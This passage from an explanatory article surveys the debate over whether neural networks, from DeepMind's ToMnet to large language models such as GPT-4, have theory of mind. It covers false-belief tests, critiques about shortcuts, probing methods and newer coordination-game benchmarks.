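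A stronger objection in the same article is that ToMnet trained on millions of examples from the same kind of maze in which it was tested. Children don't acquire theory of mind by taking the Sally-Anne test repeatedly; the test samples an ability they developed elsewhere, in a much richer world. The control without swaps answers only part of this objection, since everything else in the maze was familiar.

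### The ToMnet-N reconstruction

Researchers who have built later versions of ToMnet disagree about what such networks learn. Dung Nguyen, Phuoc Nguyen and colleagues, in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, treat it as established that a trained observer can infer beliefs, including false ones. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin, in the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, attribute the success of their ToMnet-N to pattern recognition and targeted training rather than to inference about mental states.

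To make shortcuts less likely, they used a map generator to give ToMnet-N more varied mazes and removed the mental state net, which they describe as a module for historical trajectories that encourages the network to rely on spurious cues. In the 2018 design, however, this module reads the current episode, not earlier ones. Without it, ToMnet's prediction net would receive only the agent's character and the current grid, so it could not tell that a swap had happened or where the blue object used to be. ToMnet-N's step-by-step predictor may make up for some of this. Even so, ToMnet-N's results are weak evidence about whether the mental state net infers mental states, because ToMnet-N lacks that module.

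Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin also offer little evidence for their explanation. They give no scores, and they cite Rabinowitz and colleagues for their figure of about 10% false-belief training data. That figure probably comes from the 0.1 probability of a swap in the 2018 mazes, but some of those swaps happened in full view of the agent and created no false belief. The control without swaps also shows that the original network did not need them.

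Their argument is stronger when they contrast the millions of trajectories such networks need with how readily young children come to understand others. This is a good reason to doubt that ToMnet learns as children do, but it is not evidence about what the network represents once it has learned.

### The appeal to Dennett

Rabinowitz and colleagues anticipated some of this in their introduction. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that people's understanding of one another depends on how useful their models of each other are for tasks such as prediction and planning, not on how closely those models match what is going on inside other people's heads. On this view, if ToMnet predicts well what agents with false beliefs will do, it is a mistake to demand some further fact that makes its understanding real.

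This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ToMnet should reproduce the inner workings of the agents it watches, since people don't do that either. But it does not help when two observers make the same predictions in one maze and different predictions in another. Dennett's standard then favours the observer whose predictions hold up more widely, and networks modelled on ToMnet did badly when Shu, Gandhi and their colleagues changed the situation. The standard also mentions planning, which ToMnet never had to do. Rabinowitz and colleagues left putting ToMnet inside an agent that acts among others to future work.

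### Evidence that could separate the two

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test designed so that an animal could not pass by following behavioural rules alone. The animal first tries two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that look the same apart from their colour. It then watches someone else wear a pair. The wearer's behaviour doesn't show whether they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience with the goggles. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, consider such experience-projection tests the best way to tell mind reading from behaviour reading. They tested 92 dogs and found no evidence that the dogs used their own experience.

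Great apes have done better. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues let one group of apes discover that a barrier was see-through from close up, while another group found the same barrier opaque. Both groups then watched a video in which a person stood behind the barrier while someone moved an object. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque were more likely to look where the person would go if that person had not seen the move. Kano told Kyoto University, however, that the team planned to test further explanations that do not involve theory of mind.

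ToMnet could not take this test as it stands, because it always sees the whole grid and has never experienced a blocked view. But *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes running the test on robots that had worn either an opaque or a transparent blindfold. When the robots later received identical visual input, they behaved differently depending on which blindfold they had worn. Their designers had built the model around self-experience, however, so the result does not show that a network would develop this ability by watching others.

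An experiment closer to the 2018 design would change what blocks an agent's view. Researchers could train ToMnet on agents limited only by distance, then show it a few episodes of agents that cannot see through walls. If ToMnet relies on the distance rule, it should expect these agents to react to a swap one square away on the far side of a wall. If it learned from those episodes that they don't, that would be the kind of varied evidence Halina asks for. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an observer could understand beliefs and still not know that walls are opaque.

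Researchers can also examine the inside of the network in far more detail than they can a chimpanzee's brain. Aru and colleagues recommend linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a network's internal activity contains a given piece of information. A probe could test whether ToMnet's mental-state embedding contains the location where an agent thinks the blue object is. This would require a version of ToMnet that had never trained on agents' reported beliefs, since that training teaches the network to carry the information. Researchers could then change the stored location and see whether the predicted path changes with it. A survey in the proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues describes similar work on language models.

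Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a rough version of the second step. They shuffled the mental-state embeddings, so that the network received one from a different example. Its error in predicting the next action rose from 0.73 to 1.20, higher than the 0.86 of a network without a mental state net. ToMnet therefore relies on what the embedding contains. But shuffling replaces everything in the embedding, including any record of the agent's route, so the result can't show whether the embedding represents beliefs.

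Even a successful probe would not settle whether ToMnet attributes beliefs, because psychologists disagree about what theory of mind requires. Halina and the sceptics use a minimal definition, on which a mind reader needs only an internal variable that reliably tracks another's mental state. A map of what each agent last saw would probably qualify. Halina notes that others, following the psychologist Josef Perner, also require the mind reader to represent a belief as a representation, something that can be right or wrong about the world. It is much less clear what evidence in ToMnet's weights would show that.

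## The same dispute over large language models

Most of the argument over machine theory of mind is now about large language models, which learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Researchers can ask such a model where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne test and get an answer in words, whereas with ToMnet they had to infer a belief from predicted movements. But the model's training text may have included the test and its answer many times.

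### From gridworlds to stories

Text versions of the false-belief test are slightly older than ToMnet. *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) presented false-belief tasks for networks that answer questions about short stories. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) extended them. Alison Gopnik, a co-author of the second paper, told *Science* in the summer of 2018 that ToMnet did not match children.

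In a typical story, Anne and Sally enter a kitchen where the milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In another version, Sally stays and sees the move. In a third, Sally comes back after Anne has left and sees the milk in the pantry, so Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. Each story comes with one of four questions: where the milk was at first, where it is now, where Sally will look, or where Anne thinks Sally will look.

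Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of network on these stories, and none reached the required accuracy of more than 95% across all the tasks. A memory network usually answered the question about Anne correctly, although people find that question the hardest. In stories with a false belief, it often got the simpler question about Sally wrong, probably because, of the two questions, only the one about Anne has the same answer in both kinds of false-belief story. When the researchers altered the data so that the question about Sally also had a single answer, which was now sometimes incorrect, the network scored close to 100%. It had apparently learned which answer went with which type of story rather than who had seen what.

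*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) then showed that the stories were so regular that a handful of rules could score 100% without keeping track of the characters. To predict where Sally will look, one rule checks whether the word "exited" appears after the sentence that first places the object. If it does, the rule answers with the last location mentioned before the final "exited". Otherwise, it answers with the last location mentioned.

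Le and colleagues wrote a less predictable set of stories, ToMi, with shuffled events and irrelevant characters. They also asked six questions about every story and gave credit only if a model answered all six correctly:

$$\text{Acc}_J(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\;\prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ is the set of questions about story $s$, $\hat{a}_q$ is the model's answer to question $q$, and $a_q$ is the correct answer. A single wrong answer makes the product zero. On this measure, the rules scored 36.5% and the best network scored 66.8%. When a character had a false belief, two of the three networks correctly predicted where that character would look only 13% and 10% of the time. Networks that usually answered with the object's real location would score about that low.

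The debate over large language models grew out of these text tests more than from ToMnet's method. Nematzadeh and colleagues cite ToMnet only in passing, among works on machines that will have to interact with people. Le and colleagues say its evaluation mixes theory of mind with separate problems, such as meta-learning, that question answering avoids.

### The case for language models

The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 90% of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95%. OpenAI had not designed either model to reason about beliefs. Kosinski suggested that the ability might be a by-product of learning language, because text often describes people who believe different things.

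Reviewers asked for changes, and the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), uses a much harder test. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another about what she tells a friend she has found. Three control stories give Sam a true belief: she looks inside first, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" in all four stories. To solve the task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly, which a model choosing at random between the two words would do about once in 65,000 attempts.

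GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 20% on the revised test, and GPT-4 from 95% to 75%. The revised test therefore removed most of the early evidence for theory of mind in GPT-3.5 but left most of it in place for GPT-4. A model that always answered that the character was wrong would fail the controls, and one that had memorised the classic stories would still have to adapt them.

Kosinski equates GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds. The children's results come from a review of 178 earlier studies, which used different stories and generally easier scoring. The comparison is therefore indirect, like the one *New Scientist* made for ToMnet, but here the difference in scoring favours the children. Kosinski cites the text-based tests of Nematzadeh and colleagues, but not ToMnet.

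Kosinski also argues that a network might really have theory of mind. If every neuron in a person's brain were replaced with a device that does exactly the same job, the replica should still understand other people, although no single device does. Theory of mind must therefore appear somewhere between one artificial neuron and a full replica, and Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models have reached that point. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no network could ever understand minds, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 does or doesn't.

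In a broader comparison, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 adults on five kinds of test, with new items written for the four that were already public. People and models both scored almost perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters in a set of "strange stories" say things that are not literally true. It did worse than people only on faux pas, in which someone gives offence without knowing it.

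In one of these stories, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

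LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored higher than people on the faux pas test. The right answer to the test's key question is always that the speaker did not know. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the speaker probably did know, and LLaMA2-70B answered these no differently from versions that gave no clue either way. Its high score came at least partly from a bias towards attributing ignorance.

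### Small changes to the stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, answered Kosinski's first version within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and made small changes that should change the answer. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

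| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
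| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last change is the most damaging because it doesn't make the story harder. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should know where it is. A model that had learned "people look where the thing isn't" from many Sally-Anne stories would make this mistake.

The answers also depended on wording and even spacing, so whatever ability the model had was not robust. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured the correct answer, "popcorn", when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported that the model got this wrong too, but he later traced the error to an extra space between two sentences of the story.

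Kosinski objects that Ullman picked two tasks out of 40, and that a few failures are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Ullman had already argued that averages are the wrong measure. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised its answers, and a score of 99% would not show this. The argument is convincing for GPT-3.5, whose score later fell sharply under Kosinski's own controls. GPT-4 kept most of its score even though the controls included a character who is told the truth, much as in two of Ullman's changes, so the argument is less convincing there.

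However, when Strachan and colleagues tried alterations like Ullman's in late 2023, the GPT models, including GPT-4, did poorly. The 757 people who took part did poorly too, failing on half of the alterations, although Ullman had assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find them trivial. People still did better than the models, but failing an altered story does not prove that someone has no theory of mind.

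Kosinski had also suggested that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested explanations of this kind by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This partly supports Kosinski, but working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind.

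Shapira and colleagues, in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, took the same approach across a wider range of tests. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the reactions of the people around it. Shapira and colleagues found that models that passed standard items failed altered ones, and concluded that shallow rules could explain the successes. On their own altered false-belief test, the best model answered 70% of the 183 questions correctly.

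### Patterns only a machine would notice

The way researchers write a test can also give a model a shortcut. Soubki and Rambow (2025) surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, which mentions ToMnet only as early work that did not use language. Almost all the studies checked their material for problems that a person could spot, but fewer than half looked for statistical patterns that only a machine might exploit. Every study that reported a model outperforming people had skipped this second check.

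Soubki and Rambow tested whether this mattered by training three language models, tiny by current standards, directly on four of the tests. If such a small model gets nearly everything right, the test probably contains a pattern that gives away the answers. The small models averaged between 93% and 100% on SimpleToM and BigToM, where large models had done very well, and between 49% and 66% on FANToM and Common-ToM, where large models had struggled.

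This is good evidence that high scores on the first two tests mean little by themselves. It does not show that the large models used the patterns, because nobody had trained them on those tests, and Soubki and Rambow acknowledge that the tests may just be easy. Their classification is also harsh on Strachan and colleagues, who designed extra faux pas stories to detect a shortcut and found one.

### Why the studies have not converged

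Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that the two sides are often answering different questions. When people observe an action $A$, they infer a mental state $M$ by some mental procedure $f$, so that $f(A) = M$. A model observes the same action and infers $M'$ by its own procedure $f'$. Researchers who say that a model has theory of mind usually mean that it gives the answers people give ($M' = M$). Those who deny it usually mean that the model reaches its answers in some other way ($f' \neq f$), which can be true even of a model that gives the same answers as people.

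The distinction also applies to the dispute over ToMnet. Rabinowitz and colleagues appealed to Dennett in judging the network by whether its predictions were right, while critics who called it a behaviour reader were asking how it produced them.

Hu and colleagues think research should aim at the procedure. They recommend tests such as AGENT because it checks whether a model can apply a principle in a new situation. The version of ToMnet built by Shu and colleagues did badly on that test. But psychologists do not agree on what $f$ is in people. Some think people reason from a theory of how minds work, others that they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others that they go straight from visible cues to mental states. If the last view is right, a behaviour reader might be closer to people than its critics suppose.

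Whichever question researchers ask, a test can overstate or understate a model's ability. A company may retrain its model on the items it failed, which raises the score without making the model's reasoning more general. A model may also correctly predict that someone will look for a fork in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. On the other hand, a model may fail because a story is long or depends on physics, and researchers add more of these demands as they try harder to find items that models fail. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on the same items and using fixed, published versions of models.

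Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people either. Ullman (2023) thinks one can reject both conclusions. A test may be a good guide to what children understand, because children have seen far less language than a model has and probably work differently, but still be a poor guide for machines. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, are more sympathetic to Kosinski's argument, but want researchers to rule out other explanations, such as learned associations, one by one, as animal researchers do. Halina asked for the same kind of varied evidence about chimpanzees.

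Researchers can also study $f'$ by looking inside the models. Hu and colleagues describe work by Jamali and colleagues (2023), who used stories written for single-neuron recordings in people and found that a language model's internal activity carries information about whether a character's belief is true or false. As with ToMnet, finding the information would not show that the model uses it.

### From stories to games

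Newer models have long since overtaken the ones scored above, and researchers have been moving from stories to tasks in which a model has to act. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives one reason for this shift. Behaviour reading is enough to pass the Sally-Anne test, but someone who understands how beliefs cause actions should also be able to plan how to change a belief.

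*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also points out that models tested on SimpleToM were good at stating what a character knew but much worse at predicting what the character would do. With ToMnet, by contrast, predicting actions came first.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models on a game of coordination. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word related to neither. The best choice depends on who knows what:

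- If both players know each other's profession, they should choose the word related to both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the second player's word, since the second player has no way of guessing the first's.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose the common word.

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly always in the first two conditions. In the third, it did poorly unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded only about 20–30% of the time in the second condition. In the third, they almost always failed without that instruction and succeeded 10–30% of the time with it. Typically, at least one player chose a word that suited its own profession, as though the other player knew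 what that profession was.

This is better evidence than another score on Sally-Anne stories, because the right word changes with what each player knows, so memorising a story doesn't help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the lists of words, which may have made it easier for two copies of that model to agree. Most of the others were small models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the gap is better evidence of the effect of size than of a limit on language models. Newer models than Gemini 3.1 Pro may have no trouble with the third condition.

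### What carries over from ToMnet

The suspicion that a model relies on shortcuts applies almost unchanged to language models. ToMnet could have used distance in place of belief in the gridworld, much as LLaMA2-70B relied on a tendency to attribute ignorance in faux pas tests. Doubts about what the tests measure have, if anything, grown stronger, because language models may have been trained on text describing false-belief tests, whereas ToMnet was not.

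Alan Wagner's complaint about the simple setting largely does not apply to language models, which learn from text about almost every kind of human situation. Strachan and colleagues tested them on irony, hints and social blunders, none of which a gridworld contains. Joanna Bryson expected that chatbots would come to seem a lot like humans, and her prediction has held up well. Wagner's complaint still applies in one respect, because researchers mostly test language models as onlookers, as they did ToMnet. Only one of the 16 studies that Soubki and Rambow surveyed made the model a participant.

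The breadth of the training text also makes it hard to run an equivalent of ToMnet's control without swaps on GPT-4. Stories about mistaken people appear throughout that text, and outsiders don't know exactly what it contains. Kosinski replies that one would expect the ability to arise from such exposure, since children also learn about minds from stories and conversation. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could manage without such examples.
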